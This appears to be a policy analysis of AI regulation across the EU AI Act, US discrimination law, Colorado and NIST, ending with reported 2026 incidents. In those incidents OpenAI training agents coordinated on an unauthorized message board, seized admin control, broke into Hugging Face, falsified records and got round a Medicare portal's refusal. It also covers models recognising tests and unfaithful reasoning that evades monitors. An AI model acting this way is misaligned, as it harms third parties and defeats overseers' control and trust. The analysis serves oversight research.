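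The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk has no minimum number of deaths and no single-incident rule. It covers harm to fundamental rights, which include non-discrimination and the protection of personal data. One of the act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, mentions harmful bias and damage to privacy among the possible systemic risks, but recitals only guide interpretation and impose no duties. The act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the figure in the American laws.

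Developers can show that they meet the act's duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. The first draft, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination alongside cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. The third draft, from March 2025, moved discrimination to a separate list of risks that developers could consider.

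Several Members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the act protested to the Commission that provisions they had meant to be mandatory were voluntary in the draft code. The European office of the Center for Democracy & Technology also objected to the treatment of fundamental rights. Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process because it thought the code did too little to protect reliable information.

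The final code, published in July 2025, requires every signatory to its safety chapter to assess four risks: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It mentions discrimination, privacy and non-consensual intimate images only as examples of other risks. But a signatory must also list any other risks its model could pose to the interests in the act's definition of systemic risk, including fundamental rights. It then considers features such as how fast the harm would spread, whether anyone could reverse it and whether a few actors or events could set off disproportionately large harm. If it concludes that a risk is systemic, it must treat that risk as it treats weapons, with scenarios, tests, criteria for an acceptable level of risk, and safeguards.

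A signatory therefore has to consider discrimination but may decide that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind. It could fairly argue from the definition that biased hiring is hardly specific to high-impact capabilities, because much weaker models also discriminate. That argument is less convincing for a model that infers private facts about millions of people, since a more capable model may make better inferences. A signatory that left both risks out would still have had to go through the assessment first, whereas OpenAI's five criteria require no comparable step.

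The Grok images show a weakness in the process. xAI signed the code's safety chapter in the summer of 2025, months before users began asking Grok to undress people. When the Commission opened proceedings in January 2026, it used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, because its power to fine model developers under the AI Act did not begin until August 2026. Meta refused to sign any of the code, but the AI Act's duties still apply to it.

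### A hiring screen under American law

Discrimination law is much older than these rules, and one example shows how it divides responsibility. Suppose a retailer with shops in Chicago and Lyon uses a general-purpose model to rank job applicants. The model ranks people with employment gaps lower, and many of them are mothers.

In Chicago, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits both intentional sex discrimination and "disparate impact", in which a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than another without good reason. A rejected applicant first has to show that the ranking disadvantages women. The retailer can answer that its criteria are job-related and necessary for the business, but she can still win if it refused to adopt an equally good and less harmful alternative. She doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. This matters because a model has no intentions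 in the legal sense and the retailer may not know about the fault.

The retailer has to answer her claim, because Title VII applies to employers, employment agencies, unions and their agents, and a developer is normally none of these. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that a vendor of hiring software could count as an employer's agent if employers had handed it the job of screening applicants. The ruling allowed the case to continue but did not decide whether Workday's software discriminated.

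Workday designed its product for hiring, whereas a company such as OpenAI sells access to a model that customers also use for other tasks, such as writing emails. OpenAI forbids customers to automate employment decisions without human review. That rule would make it harder to argue that the retailer had delegated the screening to OpenAI, so it helps keep the liability with the customer as well as helping to protect applicants.

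Federal enforcement has weakened for disparate-impact claims, where it matters most in the example. In April 2025, President Donald Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII against private employers, then decided to close its pending complaints based only on disparate impact. Applicants can still sue, but few can afford to gather the evidence, and an applicant can't tell from her own rejection how the model ranked other people.

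State law offers more. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, intended or not. California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, treat a vendor that screens applicants for an employer as the employer's agent. From January 2027, a California privacy rule will also require many businesses to tell people about automated decisions on matters such as hiring, and generally to let them opt out. Texas's AI law, by contrast, prohibits intentional discrimination and specifies that disparate impact alone does not prove intent. Texas also offers a defense to companies that substantially comply with NIST's profile of the AI RMF for generative AI.

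Testing requirements are rarer. New York City requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools and publish a summary, but it doesn't place this duty on the tools' developers. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Some of the others may not have used a covered tool, since the city defines such tools narrowly and lets employers decide whether theirs qualifies. Chicago probably couldn't copy the law, because SB 315 reserves AI regulation to the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

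### The same screen in Europe

In Lyon, the retailer is subject to French discrimination law, which follows EU directives, and to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The GDPR places most duties on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to use personal data. The retailer is the controller of the applicants' data. It generally may not let a machine alone make a decision with serious consequences for a person, and where an exception applies, it must usually let that person obtain human review.

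A retailer cannot avoid this rule by having a manager approve whatever the model recommends. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. A vendor that scores applicants could therefore have duties of its own. The model's developer probably would not have them if it only supplied the model and processed the data on the retailer's instructions.

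Under European privacy law, developers are legally responsible for the personal data they train on. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, said that a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting someone's data from it, directly or through ordinary questions, is insignificant. This is close to a test for memorized data. If a model fails, the developer needs a lawful basis for processing the data, but failure does not automatically prevent a release.

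The GDPR also covers the inference of private facts, which the frontier frameworks mostly ignore. The Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that information indirectly revealing a person's sexual orientation gets the same special protection as an explicit statement of it. An advertiser that used a model to guess which social media users were gay would need those users' explicit consent or another exception. The law penalizes the advertiser for using the model this way, but it doesn't limit how good a developer can make the model at guessing.

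The AI Act's high-risk rules are the part of European law that comes closest to making fairness a condition of release. They cover systems for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. A provider must check its training and test data for bias, document the system, allow for human oversight and complete an assessment before selling or using the system. These duties were to begin in August 2026, but the EU has delayed them to December 2027 for hiring and other listed uses, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

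The provider is usually the company that turns a model into a hiring product. If the retailer uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants, the retailer can become the provider and take on all the provider's duties. The developer of the underlying model must give companies that build on it enough information to understand the model's abilities and limits. The developer must also document for the authorities its methods of detecting bias in training data, where applicable, but the act does not require it to give its customers a bias score.

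| Law | Who answers for the hiring screen | What the model's developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| US discrimination law | The employer | Usually nothing, unless a court treats it as the employer's agent |
| California's employment rules | The employer, and a vendor that screens for it | Usually nothing, unless it also does the screening |
| GDPR | The employer, and possibly a vendor that scores applicants | Justify its use of personal data in training |
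| EU high-risk rules, from December 2027 | The provider of the hiring system, and the employer that uses it | Inform companies that build on the model; keep records for the authorities |

In every case, therefore, someone other than the developer has a legal duty not to discriminate, which counts in favor of specialization. But almost no rule requires the developer to measure the bias in its model and report it to the employer. The employer is legally responsible for discrimination it may be unable to detect, so the law leaves much the same gap as the frontier frameworks.

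### Colorado's AI Act and federal pre-emption

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 tried to close part of that gap, and it linked developers' responsibility for fairness to NIST more closely than any earlier American law. It required both developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A company that followed the AI RMF and corrected its own violations could use that as a legal defense.

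Colorado's act never took effect. The state first postponed it from February to June 2026. In April 2026 xAI sued to block it, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. The next month, the state replaced the act with a narrower law, due to apply from January 2027. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care, so developers will have no general duty in Colorado to guard against discrimination. It relies instead on human review and on giving applicants notices and explanations of automated decisions.

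Federal pre-emption, in which national law overrides state law, could remove more state protections. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds. The order singled out Colorado's act, claiming that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results.

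An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. When Illinois acted in July 2026, Levi and colleagues still described an emerging patchwork of state AI laws rather than a national rule. New York has left limited room for a federal rule, since the office that administers the RAISE Act may accept federal law or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reports, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

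If Congress overrode the state laws, the effect on catastrophic risk and bias rules would depend on what replaced them. A national version of SB 53 would preserve the duties on catastrophic risk. Title VII would also survive, but developers might escape state rules on bias without facing any federal ones. The critics worry that laws modeled on the frameworks will omit fairness, but the Colorado case suggests that political opposition to discrimination rules, which the frontier frameworks did not cause, is at least as great a danger.

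### The revision of the AI RMF

NIST faces similar pressure. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the AI RMF. By August 2026, NIST had not published a revised text. A notice in the online edition of its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) described the new version as in progress, and the summary below the notice still listed all seven characteristics, including fairness.

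A narrow edit would leave the characteristic in place, since its title, "fair, with harmful bias managed", contains none of the words on the White House's list. Other passages are more likely to be changed. One category under "govern" asks organizations to prioritize diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in their workforce, NIST explains fairness partly in terms of "equality and equity", and the summary calls for technology that is "equitable and accountable". NIST could cut these phrases and still tell companies to test whether a model gives mothers lower scores.

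NIST would find it harder to remove fairness altogether. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress told NIST to define common aspects of trustworthiness, including fairness and bias, and the White House cannot change that law through an action plan.

Third, NIST could keep the word "bias" but change its main meaning. The Action Plan also calls for the government to buy models free from "top-down ideological bias". Anthropic's test of political even-handedness addresses this concern. An AI RMF that emphasized this kind of bias could still have a fairness characteristic but do little for job applicants.

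If the revision removes fairness from the AI RMF, critics who rely on NIST's remark about the weakest characteristic would lose official support, though their reasons for wanting a hospital's or employer's model tested would be as good as before. Defenders of specialization could no longer point to the AI RMF as the place where companies find guidance on the harms their frontier frameworks omit. The revision could also change what state laws refer to. SB 53 mentions "national standards" without naming an edition, so a developer could cite a revised AI RMF as easily as the current one.

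NIST is still working on other characteristics. In April 2026, it released a plan for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. In July, it published draft templates for the documentation companies release about their AI systems, which is relevant to transparency.

The agency is also planning guidance on AI incidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that it may cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions as well as cyberattacks. That could include ordinary reliability failures, but it is not yet clear whether NIST will count a discriminatory output as an incident.

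### The new names and remits of the AI institutes

Government testing bodies have shifted their focus toward the risks that the frontier frameworks cover. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute's new priorities were risks from weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

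In the United States, the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The center, which is part of NIST, was to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Dinner (2026), in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*, reported on the executive order that led to the second change and tells agencies to refer to AI as "super intelligence". By the end of September, NIST had retitled its main AI page to match but still listed the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name.

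NIST's partnership with industry has changed in the same direction. In May 2026, the AI Safety Institute Consortium, with about 280 members, became the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, as FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported. One of its six task groups has "bias" in its title. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*, that group is supposed to help intelligence analysts use language models by looking for solutions to misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and flawed reasoning. This work is not about fair treatment, so it would do little for a job applicant.

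Britain offers better evidence for specialization, because another public body covers some of what the institute leaves out. The Information Commissioner's Office, the privacy regulator, audited companies that develop or supply AI recruitment tools and published its findings in November 2024. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed people's sex or ethnicity from their names. The office made nearly 300 recommendations. It audited specialist vendors, not frontier model developers, but it could examine their tools before an applicant had to bring a case.

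The American division of labor is weaker on both sides. CAISSI helps test frontier models before release, but CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October 2026 that the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House. In November, an Associated Press story relayed by the Albanian news site 24 Ore as *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale do të raportojë* said that the center had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics feared that the center might soften its findings if it answered to the White House, while others thought the move could bring it influence and money.

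American federal agencies have pulled back from addressing unintentional discrimination without building up a well-funded, independent center for catastrophic risk. Giving up one job has therefore not guaranteed that public bodies will do the other thoroughly.

### NIST's guidance on misuse

NIST's most direct guidance to frontier developers is a separate document, AI 800-1. Its second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), concerns deliberate misuse that threatens public safety or national security. It sets seven objectives for developers:

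1. Identify how someone might misuse the model.
2. Plan how to manage that risk.
3. Protect the model from unauthorized access where necessary.
4. Measure the risk of releasing it.
5. Put safeguards in place before release.
6. Monitor misuse and respond to it.
7. Publish how the company manages the risk.

This structure is nearly the same as a frontier framework's, which suggests that NIST also saw value in a specialized document. NIST states that the draft does not address all important risks and refers readers to the AI RMF and other guidance for the rest. The draft also excludes accidental harms, so an employer who innocently uses a biased model falls outside its scope. This narrow guidance therefore depends on a broader framework that the government is now rewriting.

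NIST's draft is narrower than the AI RMF but wider than the company frameworks. Alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks, it lists sexual images of children and non-consensual intimate images of real people as current harms from misuse. A company that followed the draft would have to consider, before release, whether its model could turn a photograph of a stranger into a nude image. The draft shows that a document about serious misuse can cover such images even though each one has few victims.

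NIST also acknowledges most of the problems that developers raise about testing for fairness. General-purpose models have too many uses to predict them all, test results may not carry over to real situations, and harm depends on other people's behavior as well as the model's abilities. The draft still gives the main role to the initial developer, because it knows most about the model's design and can reduce risks across many later products. This reasoning applies equally to bias in the model itself, although NIST did not apply it there.

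The guidance may never have much force. Comments on the second draft closed in March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* listed no final version that December. On November 24, 2026, NIST released a related document, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment until February 22. "Uplift" is the extra ability people gain from using AI, which OpenAI's thresholds for biological weapons are also meant to measure. Developers may get a common method for judging how much a model helps a novice before NIST decides what guidance on fairness its main framework will include.

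## Whether preventing catastrophe requires explainability and accountability

The frontier frameworks cover explainability and accountability only in part. If developers need both to prevent a catastrophe, this gap makes the frameworks less effective at their own goal. Even if other laws and policies dealt with every harm the frameworks leave out, such as unfair hiring, people concerned only with catastrophic risk should still object to the gap.

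### Different audiences for explanations and answers

If a bank uses a frontier model to screen loan applications, a rejected applicant will want to know which facts counted against her and how to dispute them. An engineer at the company that trained the model may want to know whether it is pursuing a goal nobody gave it. NIST's definitions allow for both kinds of explanation, but only the engineer's question is obviously connected to catastrophe.

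Accountability varies in the same way. A board can delay a launch or dismiss an executive, but it depends on managers for the facts. A regulator can demand documents and impose fines, within its legal powers. A person or company that a model harms may be the first to notice the problem, but usually can't see what happened inside the developer or force it to change.

The claim therefore needs to be tested separately for each audience, by asking whether giving that audience explanations or being accountable to it would make a catastrophe less likely. A right to an explanation may fail this test even if it is worth having for other reasons.

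### Interpretability in alignment assessments

Anthropic plans to use mechanistic interpretability in its alignment assessments once a model reaches the threshold for automated research. By then, AI systems might do much of the research behind the company's risk assessments, and they might be good at deception. Anthropic wants such assessments to account for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated key evidence. A model's good behavior in a test would then prove little, because the model might have recognized the test. Evidence from inside the network depends less on how the model behaves when tested.

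Anthropic also plans to have people try to defeat its auditing methods, to find out whether those methods work. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) already describes an experiment of this kind. The researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams, who did not know what it was, to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model as a customer would, failed. Because the training data also helped, the experiment supports inside access in general more than interpretability by itself, and its evidence is limited to one artificial model.

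Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that researchers found internal representations that were active when the model seemed to recognize a scenario as artificial. When they suppressed some of these representations, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Its good results had therefore depended partly on recognizing the tests, which the test scores alone could not have revealed. Anthropic's August 2026 risk assessment still listed this problem.

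The policy is vague about what should follow from such a finding. Anthropic promises to use interpretability "meaningfully" and to publish noteworthy results, but it specifies no result that would lead it to hold back a model. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that they have not trained dangerous goals into their models. It says this argument would likely rely on restrictions on what AI systems can access, code review, monitoring, and evidence that the models do not tend to deceive. Interpretability could supply some of that evidence, but a developer could make the argument without it.

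Anthropic comes closest to a binding rule for when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, and would delay development and deployment as needed. Interpretability might be an important part of that argument. But Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether it is clearly ahead.

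### Written reasoning as a warning system

A model's chain of thought is easier to use than its internals because it is mostly in ordinary language. In the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, one agent wrote that using a leaked credential against the company was "arguably unauthorized", then discussed whether to continue. Anyone reading this at the time would have had good reason to stop the test.

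Nobody was reading it, because OpenAI's monitors were not running on these tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This is the best available evidence that insight into a model can prevent serious harm, but it is the company's own estimate. OpenAI also improved its monitors' ability to catch this type of behavior after learning what had happened, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar problem.

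The monitors also helped OpenAI investigate the causes. When it reviewed the reasoning from a training run that had contributed to the main model in the attack, it found that complex forms of cheating had become more common as training continued. Training had rewarded some of that cheating. A developer that saw such a trend during training could correct it before the model reached a cybersecurity test.

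However, a model's written reasoning does not always accurately describe how it reached its answer. In 2025, Anthropic researchers put hints in test questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only about a quarter of the time. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that its model's written reasoning had become less monitorable, meaning that reading it was a less dependable way to detect what the model was doing. A developer could lose part of this safeguard without the model crossing any threshold for weapons or cyberattacks.

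That would be a good reason to make monitorability a condition of release, but the main frameworks do not require it. OpenAI places a model in a higher risk tier if it can evade such monitoring and now requires the monitors to run on its most capable models, but it has not published a minimum share of bad behavior that they must catch. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind called automated monitoring of a model's explicit reasoning a reasonable safeguard against early forms of deception, and said that models able to reason in ways nobody could monitor might need further safeguards. None of the three companies makes release depend on showing how a model reaches its outputs.

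Researchers can explain only parts of what a large model does, so a rule requiring full understanding would be impossible to meet and would amount to a ban on frontier models. A milder rule is feasible. Before release, a developer could plant known cases of misbehavior among ordinary tasks, publish the share that its monitors caught, and hold the model back if that share fell below a stated level.

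### What OpenAI knew before the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI already had several warnings, and better monitoring would have given it another. On May 12, agents in training began using a shared internal service as an unauthorized message board, although they were supposed to be working separately. A team at OpenAI noticed some of the activity later that month. The table follows the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26.

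| Date (2026) | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team had seen an agent use the message board, and had seen agents reach the internet without permission | Incident leaders were still unaware of the board in early July |
| June 27 | Responders had traced suspicious network activity to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using the board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
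| July 5 | Responders had found that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service | Took the service offline and rebuilt it; cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 17 | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| July 19–20 | A new alert had led investigators to stolen Hugging Face credentials | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

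The attack took place between July 11 and 13. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on July 20 and told the public about its role the next day. It was therefore slow to understand what had happened, though it notified the victim quickly once it did. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

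The failure was partly one of communication. Responders knew about the message board on June 27, but on July 5 the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents still did not know that it existed or why it mattered. They treated the July 5 problem as a security fault in one service, repaired the fault and let the tests go on. Stopping the June test would not necessarily have prevented the attack, which came from tests that began after the repair. The decision to resume testing on July 7 mattered more, and the people who made it lacked information that others in the company had.

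OpenAI reached much the same conclusion. Its new procedure is supposed to specify which kinds of behavior staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who has the authority to stop a test or allow it to restart. This is accountability because it gives a particular person the duty to decide and to answer for the decision. The procedure might not have changed the outcome, since the on-call staff considered stopping the test in June and judged it unnecessary. But if staff had been required to report any such breach to a senior person, someone who could connect the earlier events would at least have known about them.

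Anthropic has a different way of informing its leadership of problems. Employees can report possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously, and they can choose a recipient other than the officer who runs the policy. The board receives an update every quarter. If a report proves correct and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must promptly notify the board, but it can choose whether to tell the public. This channel works for an employee who recognizes a violation, but an engineer who saw agents leaving notes for one another in May might have found it odd without thinking that anyone had broken a rule.

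### Who examined OpenAI's conduct

Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The Record expected the case to raise questions about liability and disclosure standards.

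Inside OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group and a board committee had a role in reviewing the company's remedies. OpenAI also invited three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both organizations that study AI risk. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 for their experiments. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The researchers state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

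The investigation was valuable for what it showed about the agents' behavior. It established that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 percent of the records the researchers examined. Any safety case that relies on such records should therefore be treated with caution.

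*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary on Redwood's website, lists the subjects that the agreement excluded: the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned remedies. Nearly all the records that the researchers read dated from July 7 or later, after the warnings in the table. The public account of who at OpenAI knew what in May and June therefore comes only from the company.

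Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they knew a serious investigation might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. This affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. A public investigator with the power to demand documents would not depend on invitations, so they would not face this pressure, and they could have asked why the tests resumed on July 7. In many countries, aviation accident investigators already work without needing the airline's permission.

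### The Australian Medicare portal

The second incident began in June 2026, while OpenAI was training models to answer questions about Australian health data and public spending. According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, an agent requested information from a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and found a way around the restriction when the portal denied the request. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent opened both public and non-public files.

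OpenAI became aware of the activity in August and notified the Australian government on September 10 through a general email inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that using this inbox delayed word to the responsible minister by another five days, according to Realtid's *AI tog hackade myndighet*, a Swedish news report. The public learned of the event on September 24, about three months after it happened.

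The government had its own failures. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reported that government systems had not detected the intrusion and that an inquiry would examine why. The summary of Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) mentions emails and texts that revealed delays and worries in Canberra.

OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day of making the connection, but took at least ten days, and perhaps more than a month, to tell Australia. One possible reason is that Hugging Face had already announced its break-in and was looking for the culprit, while nobody in Australia knew that anything had happened. A victim that hasn't noticed the harm depends on the developer to report it. The American state laws on incident reports require developers to notify state officials, but not a foreign government whose files an agent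 has opened.

Albanese raised the matter directly with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Realtid, citing NPR, reported that the Australian inquiry would also consider whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI with a crime. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Jose and Thomas that policymakers should consider enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion before writing new ones for AI. Enforcing those laws would make a developer answer to a court, regardless of what its framework contained.

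The agent is not known to have exposed anyone's private information. Richard Marles, the defense minister, said the portal held aggregated figures on health care use, with no individual claims, bank details or medical histories. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. On these accounts, the incident was a breach of confidentiality, which NIST places under security. There was still a danger to privacy, because an agent that works around a refusal on a statistics site might do the same on a site with patient files.

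### Whether a framework would have caught it

A frontier framework would probably not have prevented the Medicare intrusion. OpenAI's thresholds are based on how much damage a model could help cause, and the Preparedness Framework's safeguards at the High level mainly protect the model from thieves and the public from malicious users. In this case, the company's own agent caused the problem during training, before any release decision. The harm also fell far below both of OpenAI's numerical definitions, since nobody died and no one has reported large losses.

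The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August might have caught the workaround. The new rule covers training in which models use tools, so it would have applied to this agent if the agent was at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol model. It is harder to say whether the monitors would have treated the workaround as serious, because an agent trying a second route to a government spending figure looks much less alarming than one collecting stolen passwords.

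OpenAI's incident plan addresses the case more directly. It lists bypassing a third party's security controls among the behaviors that should trigger escalation, and it calls for clear rules on who decides whether to notify those affected. OpenAI published the plan on August 26 and wrote to Services Australia 15 days later. The delay suggests that a framework should set a deadline for telling a system's owner that an agent has entered it, and name an executive responsible for meeting that deadline. It does not show that the finished procedure will fail, because the plan described work still in progress.

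### How much this proves about individuals

A defender of specialization can accept nearly all of this. Both incidents show that a developer needs to know what its agents are doing and to answer to people who can stop them. But giving rejected loan applicants a clear explanation and a right of appeal would not have changed either incident. OpenAI could therefore add a monitorability test, an escalation rule and a deadline for notifying victims, and leave it to banks, employers and courts to provide individuals with explanations and redress.

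This reply is largely right, but the two kinds of explanation are not completely separate. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models résumés to screen, along with realistic details about the employer. Differences in interview rates between groups reached 12 percent, and the models' written reasoning gave no sign of the bias. In open models, the researchers found and neutralized the internal representations linked to race and sex, which usually reduced the difference to below 1 percent. A developer that builds such tools to look for hidden goals could also use them to look for discrimination with little extra work. But the study also shows that a monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage can miss unfairness altogether.

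Answering to outsiders can also help with safety. Hugging Face discovered the July break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved, and details from Hugging Face's investigation helped OpenAI confirm the connection. A developer that makes it easy for affected organizations to report problems, and has to respond quickly, gets warnings it might otherwise miss. Answering to individuals helps much less with safety. A company with a security team can recognize and trace an intrusion, but a rejected tenant knows only that she was refused, and her complaint is unlikely to reveal an agent out of control.

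Giving the developer insight into a model therefore passes the test as one useful safeguard among several, though the incidents do not show that it is indispensable. In testing after the attack, OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its public products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure, without anyone reading their reasoning. Stricter isolation from the internet might also have stopped the attack. Explanations for the people a model affects do not pass the test, because nothing in either case suggests that such explanations would have prevented the harm.

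The case that preventing catastrophe requires accountability is stronger than the case for explainability. In the Hugging Face case, the information existed but did not reach the people who could have acted on it, and a new detector is of little use if nobody has to respond to its alerts. That supports a duty to answer to senior management and the board. The case for answering to a regulator rests mainly on the weakness of the alternative, an outside review whose scope the company set. Notifying affected organizations would not have kept the agent out of the Medicare portal, but an earlier notice would have let Australia check its other systems sooner. Compensation and appeals for individuals remain justified for reasons other than preventing catastrophe.

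Fairness does not count as necessary for preventing catastrophe, since neither incident involved how a model treats different groups. Privacy counts only where it overlaps with security, as when the limits that keep an agent out of a statistics portal would also keep it out of patients' records.
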